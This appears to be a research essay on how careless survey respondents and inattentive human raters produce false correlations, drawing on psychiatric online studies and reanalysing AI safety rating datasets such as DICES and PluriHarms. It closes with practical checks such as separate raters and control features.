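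Zorowitz and colleagues also compared the 10% of participants that each of several other screens ranked as most suspicious. Only one pairing of a game screen with a questionnaire screen, accuracy with the infrequency items, overlapped more than chance would predict. Those two screens had fewer than 40% of their flagged participants in common, compared with about 10% expected for unrelated screens.

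Carelessness on the questionnaires can create correlations with the game even if few people were careless on both, because δy is an average difference. If most people who rushed the questionnaires played the game properly but a minority clicked through both, the group's average game score would still be lower. People who play half-heartedly can also score above chance, so they maintain the difference after researchers have excluded the worst players.

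Zorowitz and colleagues reviewed 49 online studies from 2015 to 2020 that combined a task with symptom questionnaires. Thirty-nine screened the task data in some way, but only 19 screened the questionnaires. An AI project could likewise miss careless answers if it tests raters on a few outputs with known labels but doesn't check the questionnaire they fill in about themselves.

### Does screening only remove statistical power?

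Excluding 85 people makes any correlation harder to detect, so the smaller sample alone might explain why the significant results disappeared. To test this, Zorowitz and colleagues repeatedly removed 85 people at random. The pattern of significant correlations stayed closer to the unscreened results than to the screened ones.

With 386 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.100 to reach significance, compared with about 0.113 with 301 people. Losing 85 people would therefore make only the results that had barely reached significance lose it.

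However, removing people at random doesn't show whether the screen excluded a particular kind of person. The infrequency items removed three quarters of the people above the hypomania cut-off. This narrowed the range of scores, which weakens real correlations as well as false ones. If those people really were ill and played badly because of it, screening would have hidden a real correlation.

I don't think this explains most of the change, because hypomania fell to about its normal rate after screening rather than far below it. Zorowitz and colleagues also compared a small group of depressed patients with healthy controls and found no sign that the patients failed attention checks more often. But hypomania is a different condition and could plausibly make people inattentive.

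### The effect of sample size

Researchers in this field used to think they could make up for bad online data by recruiting more people. Donegan and Gillan (2022) say in *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* that they had assumed this too, but came to doubt it after reading an early version of the fishing-game study. They accept that careless respondents can suppress, inflate or even reverse a correlation.

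Zorowitz and colleagues tested the assumption by drawing artificial samples of 100 to 300 people from their data, with 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of each sample careless. In each sample, they measured a correlation they had already identified as probably spurious, between depression and the balance of learning from successes and failures. The correlation grew with the share of careless people but didn't depend on sample size. The false positive rate rose with sample size in all but the 5% samples.

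Careless raters can still cause false findings at 5%, the exception in the artificial samples. The false correlation is weaker at that rate, so it takes more people to detect, and those samples stopped at 300. In the paranoia example, 5% carelessness gives a 23% chance of a false finding with 100 raters and a 98% chance with 1,000.

These figures assume that each rater contributes one pair of scores. A thousand ratings from 20 people aren't equivalent to ratings from a thousand people, because one careless person may account for 50 of them. If an analysis treats the ratings as independent, its results will then look more certain than they should, and they will also be biased by the carelessness.

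### The second experiment

Zorowitz and colleagues ran a second study with 393 people, a harder game and different questionnaires. By then, Prolific and CloudResearch (which supplied the MTurk participants) had introduced stricter quality controls, and 14% of participants failed an infrequency item, down from 22%.

Most of the results held up. People who failed an infrequency item again had higher scores on scales where most people report few symptoms, and the two kinds of screening still identified different people. The unscreened data again contained false correlations. Some involved personality traits that Zorowitz and colleagues had included because they had no reason to expect a relation with the game, so these correlations are hard to explain as real effects of mental illness.

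This time, screening on the game alone removed the false correlations. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that the harder game may have made poor effort easier to detect, or that the screen was more precise because it used 200 turns instead of 90. They say it is hard to predict when screening on the task alone will work, and recommend screening both parts of a study.

### Confidence, inattention and rating bias

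In the fishing game, careless people did worse, so the false correlations mostly linked symptoms to poor performance. When the second measure is itself a rating, careless people may score higher on it, which makes the false correlation positive. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) studied such a case in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*.

Several large online studies had found that people with more compulsive symptoms were more confident in their decisions. This was puzzling, because in laboratory studies, patients diagnosed with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to be less confident. In a typical online study, participants see two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, choose the one with more dots, and rate how confident they are. They also fill in symptom questionnaires.

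Sarna and colleagues proposed that inattention and rating bias could each create a false correlation between the questionnaire answers and the confidence ratings. Rating bias means that some people give high ratings and others give low ones, whatever the question. Attentive people can have this bias too, so screening out inattentive people won't remove it.

Sarna and colleagues reanalysed three published datasets, each with 437 to 497 people, to look for rating bias. Some questionnaires mix statements such as "I feel nervous and restless" with reversed ones such as "I feel pleasant", and researchers flip the scores of the reversed statements so that a high score always means more symptoms. If anxiety really affected confidence, both kinds of statement should then correlate with confidence in the same direction. But someone who always gives high ratings will seem anxious on the first statement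 and calm on the second.

On average, ordinary statements correlated positively with confidence and reversed ones negatively. The average correlations were 0.13 and −0.04 in one dataset, 0.03 and −0.09 in another, and 0.02 and −0.08 in the third. These correlations are small, but the gap between the two kinds of statement was similar in all three datasets.

Another sign of inattention was that the more rarely people endorsed a symptom, the more strongly it tended to correlate with confidence. The strength of this relation was 0.71, 0.55 and 0.52 in the three datasets. For example, the correlation between "I avoid eating when I am hungry" and confidence came largely from a small minority who said they usually or always did this and who also gave high confidence ratings. Rare symptoms might have a real connection with confidence, so Sarna and colleagues checked a fourth dataset that contained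 infrequency items. There, too, inattentive people over-reported the rarer symptoms most.

They then ran their own experiment on Prolific with 195 people, of whom 50 failed at least one of four infrequency items, such as one about rearranging the furniture to prepare for the arrival of magical beans. To measure rating bias separately, they added 14 statements unrelated to mental health, such as "I believe there are relatively few different breeds of cats". After excluding five people who did badly on the dots task, they found that inattentive participants had an average confidence of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the others. Their average score for obsessive-compulsive symptoms was 30, compared with 18.

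| Correlation with confidence | Everyone | Without inattentive people | Also adjusted for rating bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Depression | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Inattentive people made up about 24% of the analysed sample, and they scored 0.94 standard deviations higher on symptoms and 0.62 higher on confidence. According to the mixture formula, these differences alone would create a correlation of about 0.10. The first drop was actually 0.12.

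The depression questionnaire was much less exposed to both problems. Inattentive and attentive people had almost the same average score (41.1 and 40.6), so δx was close to zero. Half of its statements were reversed, which cancelled out the rating bias. The same screening and adjustment removed more than half of the obsessive-compulsive correlation but left the depression correlation almost unchanged. Neither depression correlation was statistically significant, but the comparison still makes it unlikely that screening simply weakens every correlation.

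Inattentive people were probably more confident partly because they got easier questions. The dots task became easier whenever someone did badly, which is a common way to keep accuracy similar across participants. People tended to be more confident when the questions were easier.

Sarna and colleagues do not claim that mental health and confidence are unrelated. The final correlation of 0.11 wasn't significant, but they ask readers not to make too much of that and to look instead at how far the correlation fell. They think the link between depression and low confidence is probably real. Their corrections also didn't produce the negative relation seen in obsessive-compulsive patients, which leaves part of the original puzzle unsolved.

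A larger sample wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because the screen was imperfect. Sarna and colleagues estimate that 28% of their participants were inattentive and that the four infrequency items missed about one in seven of them. That would leave roughly 5% of the screened sample inattentive. In a bigger study, a correlation of 0.11 could be highly significant and still be partly due to inattentive participants.

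### Careless people with a pattern of their own

Careless raters may also create false correlations by giving related answers to different questions, even if their average scores match everyone else's. Suppose a tenth of raters choose a random number for each output and use it for both harm and rudeness. If their scores have the same averages and spread as everyone else's, and the two scores are unrelated among attentive raters, the combined correlation will be 0.10. Raters who choose a separate random number for each question would not have this effect.

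Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, expected both kinds of careless answer to make distinct traits harder to tell apart. In his study, 436 students in Shanghai described their own personality and a roommate's. Fifty-nine failed at least three of five questions that told them which answer to choose. When Kam included these students, traits that should have been separate became more strongly correlated, and the analysis no longer identified honesty-humility, one of the six traits the questionnaire is designed to measure.

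Depending on how the questions are worded, careless answers can also weaken correlations. Ertuna and colleagues predicted this from the design of their questionnaires, and their correlations did rise slightly after screening. Their main scale contained reversed statements, which pull a careless rater's average towards the middle. The scales they compared it with had none and used a different answer format. Careless answers were therefore more likely to weaken the correlations than to create new ones. So it isn't safe to assume that a correlation in unscreened data is too strong, or too weak, without looking at how careless people answered both measures.

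### Delusion-like beliefs

Psychologists have long linked delusions to certain habits of reasoning, such as jumping to conclusions, which is usually measured with the beads task. Participants see beads drawn one at a time from a hidden jar and decide which of two jars they come from. Those who decide after one or two beads are classed as jumping to conclusions, but someone who only wants to finish quickly would be classed the same way. If that person also clicks at random on a list of strange beliefs, they will appear both hasty and delusional.

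In *Delusion-like beliefs and data quality*, Sulik, Ross and colleagues (2023) tested whether carelessness could explain these links. They recruited 1,002 people from the general population, used an animated version of the beads task that was easier to understand, and preregistered their analysis plan. When they included every participant, they reproduced the classic results. *Delusional Ideation and Data Quality*, an earlier version of the study, lists three such results: people with more delusion-like beliefs jumped to conclusions more, changed their minds too much in response to new evidence on the beads task, and were slower to give up an explanation that the evidence contradicted.

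Sulik and colleagues then removed 82 careless participants. Many of the relations became much weaker and some disappeared, but others remained. The researchers conclude that some, but not all, of the apparently well-established links may be artefacts of carelessness.

Removing 8% of the sample would have had little effect on statistical power, but it changed the correlations, as the formula would predict. If careless people made up 8% of the sample and scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on strange beliefs and 1 standard deviation higher on haste, they would create a correlation of 0.10 where there was none. In a sample of about 1,000, a correlation of that size is usually significant.

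Simply Psychology's *Jumping to Conclusions Is Not Linked to Delusional Thinking* summarises a 2025 study by Doherty and colleagues, who found no meaningful relation between jumping to conclusions and the strength of delusional beliefs, either in the general population or among people diagnosed with psychosis. This fits the idea that carelessness produced some of the earlier findings of a link, but it doesn't prove it, since a study can fail to find a relation for many other reasons.

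## Which false associations with model features can arise

In the psychiatric studies, each person supplied both measures, so people who were careless on both could create a correlation between them. AI developers usually compare outputs rather than people, asking, for example, whether longer outputs or those from a newer model are more harmful. Raters often have no influence on one of the two measures, because a computer counts the words and the developer already knows which model wrote each output.

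A search found no studies testing whether careless raters create false associations with features of AI outputs, so the conditions below are inferred from arithmetic and survey research. The nearest evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who measured how inconsistently each PluriHarms rater scored prompts on the same theme. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on the 100-point scale, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with harm scores. Inconsistent raters can therefore differ from other raters in their average scores, which is necessary for a false correlation. But inconsistency isn't the same as inattention, and this result doesn't involve any model feature.

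### When random answers only weaken an association

If a developer assigns outputs to raters at random and a computer measures each output's length, careless raters get outputs of the same average length as everyone else. Their random labels can then only weaken a real relation between length and the labels.

When harm is rare, random clicks greatly weaken its correlation with other features. Suppose half the outputs are long, and 3% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones are harmful, so length and harm correlate at 0.07. If a tenth of the ratings are random clicks that flag harm half the time, the observed rates become 7.7% and 5.9%, and the correlation falls by half. The false flags add a lot of variation to the harm labels that is unrelated to length.

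The same reasoning applies to model versions. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* describes research on how the chatbot answers people with psychotic delusions. Researchers know which version wrote each response without asking raters. Random clicking that was equally common for both versions would have pulled the ratio of 26 towards 1, so it can't explain the difference.

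Random assignment gives this protection only if the developer assigns each output to a rater separately. If the developer instead splits 20 raters at random between two models, ten for each, and two of the 20 click at random, there is a 47% chance that both rate the same model. In that case, if each model is harmful 2% of the time, the model with the two random clickers will appear harmful 11.6% of the time and the other 2%.

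The way the developer combines labels can also create a false association between harmfulness and conversation length. Suppose chatbot messages are assigned to raters separately, and the raters carelessly flag 5% of the harmless ones. If the developer counts a conversation as harmful when *any* message is flagged, 40% of harmless ten-message conversations will be mislabeled, as will 87% of harmless forty-message ones. Comparing the share of flagged messages avoids this problem.

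### When one rater supplies both labels

Some features can't be measured automatically, so a developer might ask raters to mark whether each output expresses distress and whether it contains delusional content, then check whether the two are correlated. This is much closer to the psychiatric case.

Suppose each label is true of 2% of outputs and the two are unrelated. Attentive raters are always right, but 10% of raters tick each label at random with a probability of one half. Out of 1,000 outputs, each rated by one person:

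- Each label gets 68 ticks, as "harmful" did in the earlier example with the same rates.
- About 25 outputs get both ticks, nearly all from careless raters. If the ticks were unrelated, fewer than five would.

The covariance is 0.0254 − 0.068² = 0.0207, and each label has a variance of 0.068 × 0.932 = 0.0634, so the correlation is 0.0207 ÷ 0.0634 ≈ 0.33. Outputs marked distressed are about eight times as likely to be marked delusional as other outputs, even though the true labels are unrelated.

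The false correlation depends heavily on how rare the labels are.

| Share of outputs for which each label is true | 2% careless | 5% careless | 10% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a label is very rare, almost all its ticks come from careless raters, so cutting carelessness from 10% to 2% hardly weakens the false correlation. The correlation can also be negative. If 2% of outputs are harmful and 98% are polite, the false correlation between the two labels is −0.33, and rude outputs will seem more likely to be harmful.

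Random answers have similar effects in surveys. *Random responses inflate statistical estimates in heavily skewed addictions data* (King, Kim and McCabe, 2018) used simulated and real data to show that random answers are a particular problem when most people report little or no drug use. *A Simulator of the Degree to Which Random Responding Leads to Biases* (Holtzman and Donnellan, 2017) estimated that random answers inflated two correlations between questionnaires by 0.16 and 0.26.

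But the figure of 0.33 depends on careless raters ticking half the boxes. On a checklist where the rater ticks only what applies, the quickest option is to leave everything blank. The false correlation would be close to zero if every careless rater did that, and 0.02 if they ticked each box one time in ten. Zorowitz and colleagues likewise note that giving the same answer throughout may suppress correlations when symptoms are rare.

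A few raters who tick every box can undo this advantage. If one in ten careless raters does so and the rest leave the checklist blank, the correlation is 0.35, and just 1% of all raters have created it.

### Checklists of symptom-like outputs

Checklists are a natural way to study outputs that resemble psychiatric symptoms or encourage them in users. Suppose raters check each output for five unrelated problems, such as apparent distress, paranoia, grandiosity, delusional content and encouragement of a user's delusions. If each problem occurs in 2% of outputs and 10% of raters click at random, every pair of ratings will correlate at 0.33. In a principal component analysis, which is used to find dimensions underlying a set of measures, one dimension would account for 46% of the variation, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a syndrome.

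In ordinary use, such content may be much rarer than 2%. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, notes that this figure comes from an automated analysis without peer review. The figure also counts users rather than outputs. If such outputs are about as rare, the top row of the table applies, and even 2% carelessness could create a correlation of 0.45. Researchers who write prompts to provoke these outputs will see them more often, which makes false correlations smaller.

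Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* to study whether chatbots that give mental-health support take over thinking that users should do themselves. Trained reviewers scored five attributes of the user's message and ten of the chatbot's response, and marked five risk flags yes or no. Badawi and colleagues then correlated the message scores with the response scores. Sensitive messages tended to get sensitive responses, but responses changed little when users were looking for a quick fix.

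Since the same reviewers scored both sides, carelessness could have created the first of these results. That is less likely because the reviewers were graduate students in clinical programmes, had to highlight the passages behind their response scores, and agreed with experts on 78.8% of the scores in a calibration exercise. The exercise doesn't show how carefully they worked afterwards, but random scoring would probably have linked some of the other attributes too, unless it happened to give them about the right averages.

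Attentive raters can also tick too many categories. *ECHO* (2025) asked people, mostly students, to match AI scenarios to types of harm. Some participants selected "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios with no violence, even after a preparatory lecture. If some raters interpret every category broadly, they will tick each one more often, which creates positive correlations between categories even though these raters have read everything.

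### Surveys of chatbot users

Both measures can also come from self-report, as in several recent surveys where people describe their symptoms and either what their chatbot does or how they use it. This is almost exactly the psychiatric design, so the inference is much more direct than for ratings of outputs.

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 on Prolific in July 2025. Participants reported psychosis-like symptoms and responded to 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as "AI tries to control my behavior". Buck and Maheux excluded 44 people who missed at least one of two attention checks. Among the 846 remaining participants who had used generative AI, psychosis-like symptoms and delusion-like experiences with AI correlated at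 0.40.

The published averages allow an estimate of how much of this correlation careless respondents could explain. If distress about each symptom runs from 1 to 5, someone clicking at random would score about 31 on symptoms and 48 on the AI statements, compared with actual averages of 14 and 29. According to the mixture formula, random clickers would contribute about 0.05 to the correlation if they made up 3% of the sample. They would have to make up about a fifth of the sample to produce all of it, which is implausible after screening.

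People who agree with everything have a much larger effect because their symptom scores are extreme. If 3% of the sample chose "agree" throughout, they could account for about 0.35 of the 0.40 correlation. But the survey also asked whether participants saw an AI system as a companion, therapist, friend, romantic partner or sexual partner, and the answers suggest that far fewer people agreed with everything. Anyone who did would have been in the group at elevated risk of psychosis and would presumably have said yes to "sexual partner". Only seven of the 241 people in that group said yes (2.9%, compared with 3.1% of the low-risk group). Even if all seven had agreed with everything, they would account for only about 0.09 of the correlation.

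Buck and Maheux didn't intend this question as a check, and some people who agree with every statement may not tick every relationship on a list. Still, most of the 0.40 correlation probably isn't due to carelessness. Symptoms also correlated weakly with using AI to automate tasks (0.15) and to learn (0.14). Buck and Maheux suggest that people at higher risk are more interested in chatbots generally, but a handful of people who agree with everything could account for a larger share of these small correlations than of the 0.40.

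The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs international surveys about AI, asked 1,055 people about delusional ideas and chatbots. In CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, people with more delusional ideas were more likely to:

- think AI could sense or perceive them (0.52)
- call chatbots cute (0.43)
- hide how much they used them (0.42)
- feel patronised by them (0.39)
- seek their support for beliefs that other people had dismissed (0.37).

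CIP interprets this as users wanting validation but finding constant agreement insincere. That may be right, but respondents who agree with every survey statement would also report both wanting support and feeling patronised. The published methodology describes no attention check or exclusion rule. If 10% of respondents were careless and scored two standard deviations higher on both measures, they alone would create a correlation of 0.26. That could explain much of the weaker correlations but only half of the strongest.

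### Careless raters concentrated on one group of outputs

Even a computer-measured feature can be falsely associated with ratings if careless raters see different outputs than other raters do. The simplest example is the earlier comparison of two models with 5% and 15% careless ratings. The problem is harder to notice when another feature varies between the groups.

Suppose a chatbot is harmful 2% of the time in both English and Swahili. Random clicks, half of which mark the answer as harmful, make up 2% of the English ratings and 20% of the Swahili ones, perhaps because the Swahili vendor screens its workers less. The observed harm rates are then 3.0% and 11.6%. The chatbot uses bullet points in 60% of its English answers and 20% of its Swahili ones. If the developer pools equal numbers of answers from each language, those with bullet points appear harmful 5.1% of the time, and the others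 8.7%. Bullet points seem to make the chatbot safer, although they make no difference in either language.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combined data show a relation that is absent or different within each part. *Biased Bivariate Correlations in Combined Survey Data Measured With Different Instruments* uses simulated surveys to show that pooling surveys can distort the correlation between two measures if the surveys' average scores differ because their questions differ.

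A developer can't assign outputs to raters at random across languages, because raters need to understand what they rate. The developer can instead look for the association within each language and then combine the results. The same approach applies to batches rated by different vendors, or by one vendor in different months.

### Attention that falls with length

Random assignment also fails when the output affects how carefully people read. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful regardless of length, but raters choose "harmful" or "harmless" at random, with equal probability, for 5% of the short ones and 25% of the long ones. If they label the rest correctly, they will mark 4.4% of short outputs and 14.0% of long ones as harmful, so long outputs will appear to be harmful about three times as often.

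As with overall harm rates, the direction of the error reverses when most outputs are harmful. If 80% are harmful, equally careless raters will label 78.5% of short outputs and 72.5% of long ones as harmful, so long outputs appear safer. Long outputs will also look slightly safer if raters who give up on them always click "safe", or if the harmful part comes near the end and raters only skim the beginning.

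The effort a label requires can affect whether raters choose it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking AI-suggested labels and found that they made fewer corrections when a correction took extra work. A similar bias could arise if raters had to highlight the dangerous passage whenever they marked an output harmful. Finding the passage takes longer in a long output, so raters might flag fewer long outputs. *Bias in the Loop* recommends making the workload the same whichever label is correct. For harm ratings, the developer could ask for a short explanation of every rating, or of a random sample.

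Inattentive labelling can also create false associations with conversation length. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on AI-associated delusions, cites work by Moore and colleagues linking chatbots' endorsement of delusions to longer conversations. If people had labelled whole conversations and clicked more carelessly on the long ones, their carelessness could have produced part of that link. Having people label one message at a time, without seeing how long the conversation lasted, would remove the problem.

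### Judging by an apology

Careless raters may also use a shortcut. Suppose 10% of raters read only the first sentence, call the output safe if that sentence contains an apology, and otherwise click at random. If the true harm rate is 2% both for outputs that open with an apology and for those that don't, raters will mark 1.8% of the first group as harmful and 6.8% of the second. A developer might conclude that apologising reduces harm by almost three quarters.

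*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that surface features, particularly apologetic language, can flip the safety preferences of language-model judges by up to 98%. This result doesn't show that hurried people respond the same way.

Shuffling the outputs doesn't help here, because raters use the same shortcut on every output. Using separate raters for the feature and for harm may not help either. If one rater marks outputs as "caring" because they open with an apology, and another marks them as safe for the same reason, the two labels will still correlate.

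Apologies can also be associated with safety when raters are careful and unbiased, as in Eisenstein's pizza example. Models often apologise when they refuse a request, and a refusal usually contains less dangerous material. A better test of the raters is to add an apology to half of the outputs, chosen at random, and change nothing else. Adding "I'm sorry to hear that" to a bomb recipe leaves it just as dangerous, so if the apology lowers its harm ratings, raters are responding to the cue.

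### Separate raters and control features

When both the feature and the harm need human judgment, the simplest remedy is to assign the two questions to different, randomly chosen raters. A rater who clicks at random or interprets every category broadly can then affect only one of the two labels for any output. In the two-label example, this reduces the false correlation from 0.33 to zero.

Real correlations also shrink, because two sets of careless raters now add noise independently. With one rater per label, a real correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.10. With three raters voting on each label, six in all, it would appear as 0.29. A developer who can afford only three raters could have the same people vote on both labels, but this would still leave a false correlation of about 0.07.

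*Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far chatbots defer to their users' beliefs, gives some evidence, based on comparison with AI ratings, that combining raters' judgments helps. In one of its studies, 99 Prolific raters made 1,883 judgments of 200 items. An attention check, other filters, and a requirement that each item have at least four remaining judgments reduced these to 673. Single judgments correlated at 0.54 with an AI system's judgments, while the median judgment for each item correlated at 0.77. Combining judgments reduces the effects of both honest disagreement and carelessness, so the improvement doesn't show how many raters were careless.

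False associations can also arise when raters mark a response as harmful because they expect a particular model to misbehave. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content in language models, prevented this by showing annotators the prompt and response but not the model's size, the run that produced the response, or any automated score. Annotators could also skip items, which gives tired raters an alternative to guessing.

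A developer can check for remaining false associations with a control feature that should have no relation to harm, such as whether the output mentions a musical instrument. The unrelated personality traits in Zorowitz and colleagues' second experiment served the same purpose. If mentions of musical instruments correlate with harm about as strongly as apparent distress does, the developer has little reason to believe the result for distress.

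The control has to resemble the feature of interest. The same raters must judge it, in the same format, and it must be about as rare. A feature present in half of all outputs would show no false correlation even if many raters clicked at random. A control that a computer can check is also useful. If a search finds instruments in 2% of outputs but raters tick the box for 6.8%, they are ticking boxes without good reason.

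Even a well-matched control won't reveal every shortcut. Raters who call an output safe because it apologises may still notice whether it mentions a violin. To detect this shortcut, the developer can use a control outcome, a second quality that the apology should not affect. Keeman and Keeman's study shows how this can work, although its judge was a language model. Across three generations of OpenAI models, scores rose for detecting a crisis, fell for giving safe advice, and hardly changed for empathy. A judge relying on one general impression would probably have moved all three scores in the same direction.

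## What datasets of human safety ratings show

An analyst looking for careless raters in a finished dataset needs every individual rating, the rater's ID, and preferably the time each rating took or a second rating of the same text. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items and time records. Two sets of safety ratings, DICES and PluriHarms, include much more of this information. Both teams removed some raters, but neither set out to measure how careless raters affect the results, so most of the estimates below are calculated from published figures rather than tested directly.

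### The raters DICES removed

*DICES Dataset*, written mostly by Google researchers, examines how safety judgments differ between groups of people. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where someone had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer. In the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of 990 conversations. In the smaller set, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations.

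For every conversation in DICES-350, each rater answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". Raters took a median of two minutes per conversation, and at that rate all 350 would take nearly 12 hours.

After collecting the ratings, the researchers identified low-quality raters by hand and removed 19 of 123 (15%) from the smaller dataset, DICES-350, and 13 of 173 (8%) from the larger one. Their reasons included finishing suspiciously fast compared with other raters and giving every conversation the same label. For DICES-350, they also calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. They don't state a cut-off, so another team couldn't apply the same rule to its own data.

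Giving all 350 conversations the same label is strong evidence of carelessness, because experts judged about 40% of them benign and roughly a fifth extreme. Speed is weaker evidence, because someone with firm views could read a short exchange and click "no" 16 times in under a minute. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

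The public release keeps the removed raters' answers, so anyone could compare the results with and without them. A search found no published analysis that makes this comparison. *GRASP* (2023), a method for testing whether groups of raters share a perspective, drops the same 19 raters and analyzes the other 104.

The 104 remaining raters called conversations unsafe 33% of the time. The table shows what that figure would be with the other 19 included, which at least sets limits on the difference.

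| How the 19 removed raters answered | Share of all verdicts that are "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| "No" to every question | 28% |
| Like everyone else | 33% |
| At random among the three answers | 43% |

Random clicking has such a large effect because one "yes" in 16 answers is enough to determine a conversation's label. Someone choosing at random among three options would answer "yes" at least once for 99.8% of conversations. The raters who gave every conversation the same label may therefore include both people who always clicked "no" and people who clicked at random.

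These raters would have had little effect on comparisons between conversations in DICES-350. Everyone rated every conversation, so careless raters couldn't be concentrated on one topic. That was possible in the larger set, where each person saw only some of the conversations.

Comparisons between groups of raters, the main purpose of DICES, are more vulnerable to careless raters. The published counts imply that the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men in DICES-350 but only 5 of the 62 women, a gap that would arise by chance 2–3% of the time. Suppose the attentive men and women all called 33% of conversations unsafe. If the removed raters had clicked at random, keeping them would have raised the figure to 48% for men and 38% for women. If they had answered "no" throughout, it would have fallen to 25% for men and 30% for women. In both cases, carelessness alone would have created a difference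 between men and women.

Removing raters can also distort a comparison. If some of those 14 men were fast but sincere, the exclusions discarded more men's opinions than women's.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain why the crowd was more lenient than the experts. An expert's label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these (30% of all conversations) the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Raters who clicked at random would have pushed the majority towards "unsafe". Raters who always clicked "no" would have pushed it towards "safe", but a few of them among 104 raters could change the majority only where the others were almost evenly split. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may apply a stricter standard.

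*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) examined 19 raters (not the 19 removed from DICES-350) who took part in both phases of a study of conversation safety, and called their consistency between phases inadequate. This inconsistency alone doesn't show whether they stopped reading or changed their minds.

### Attention checks in PluriHarms

For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write more than 62,000 candidate prompts at 11 levels of intended harm. They wanted cases on which people disagree, so they chose 150 prompts of which about 64% would fall in the three middle levels. This makes PluriHarms poorly suited to detecting whether random clicks inflate ratings of rare harms, since random clicks average 50 and many truthful scores are already near the middle.

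Li and colleagues screened raters with instructed items, which are attention checks that state which answer to give. Three such prompts, placed at random positions, specified a range for the score, such as 40 to 60. The researchers excluded the 8 people out of 108 who failed any of them. They also put two catch items in a questionnaire about moral values, but report exclusions only for the three prompts.

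If each range covered about a fifth of the scale, a rater who clicked at random throughout would pass all three checks about 1% of the time. Raters who lose attention now and then are much harder to catch. One who read half of the prompts and clicked at random on the rest would pass all three checks 22% of the time, and one who clicked at random on only a fifth of the prompts would pass 60% of the time.

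Ratings of six extra prompts give a better idea of how much random clicking remained after these exclusions. The 100 raters gave three plainly harmful prompts an average of 92.0 and three plainly harmless ones, such as a request for help with a résumé, an average of 6.6. Random clicks would average 50, so they could make up at most 13% of the ratings of harmless prompts, even if every attentive rater had given those prompts exactly 0. If attentive raters averaged 3, the share would be 8%. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval around 6.6 would allow up to 19%. Still, these real ratings of AI prompts suggest that random clicking was uncommon.

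### Do raters' traits explain their harm scores?

Li and colleagues tested whether 13 traits predicted how harmful people found the prompts. Ten were demographic, and three combined answers to questions about values, morals, empathy and similar qualities. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. People who reported more experience of online toxicity, or more frequent use of social media, tended to give higher harm scores. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower scores.

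Raters report their own experience of online toxicity and also give the harm scores, so careless answers could create a false correlation between the two, as with the paranoia scores in the earlier example. If people who click without reading appear to have had more exposure to toxicity and also give higher harm scores on average, exposure will seem to make raters stricter. The prompt features avoid this problem because the raters didn't supply them.

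Nothing shows that this happened in PluriHarms, and three details make it less likely:

- The demographic questions came in a separate qualifying task, so the same people would have had to be careless twice. (The psychological questionnaires came in the same session as the harm ratings, which leaves them more exposed.)
- Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relation between reported toxicity experience and how inconsistently people scored the prompts.
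- In their analysis, the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. If those raters had also exaggerated their experience of toxicity, the false correlation would have been negative, but the reported one is positive.

The small number of raters is a more serious problem. The regression included a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence about that person's traits. With 100 people, 13 traits unrelated to harm would explain about 13% of the variance in raters' averages by chance. Differences between raters' averages account for roughly a sixth of the variance in all ratings, since other figures published from the same data imply a standard deviation of about 14 points for raters' averages and about 35 for single ratings. The 13 traits would therefore explain about 2% of the variance in all ratings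 by chance alone.

Li and colleagues see the 2.3% as a small but systematic signal, and argue that traits couldn't explain much more because most of the variation lies between prompts. They may be right that experience of toxicity matters, but 100 raters are too few to establish it, even if all of them paid attention.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed PluriHarms together with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. One of their two definitions of inconsistency was a gap of at least 15 points between one person's scores for two similar texts.

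| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar texts scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with a gap of at least 15 points | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Share of inconsistent pairs for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few bad raters, but their figures overstate the inconsistency because many of the gaps they counted have a good explanation.

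The person had scored exactly the same prompt and reply twice in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases. In nearly all the others, the replies differed, so different scores might have been fair. An appendix also reports a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and doesn't explain why the two rates differ. They may differ because the larger count matched only the prompts, which would include even more pairs with different replies.

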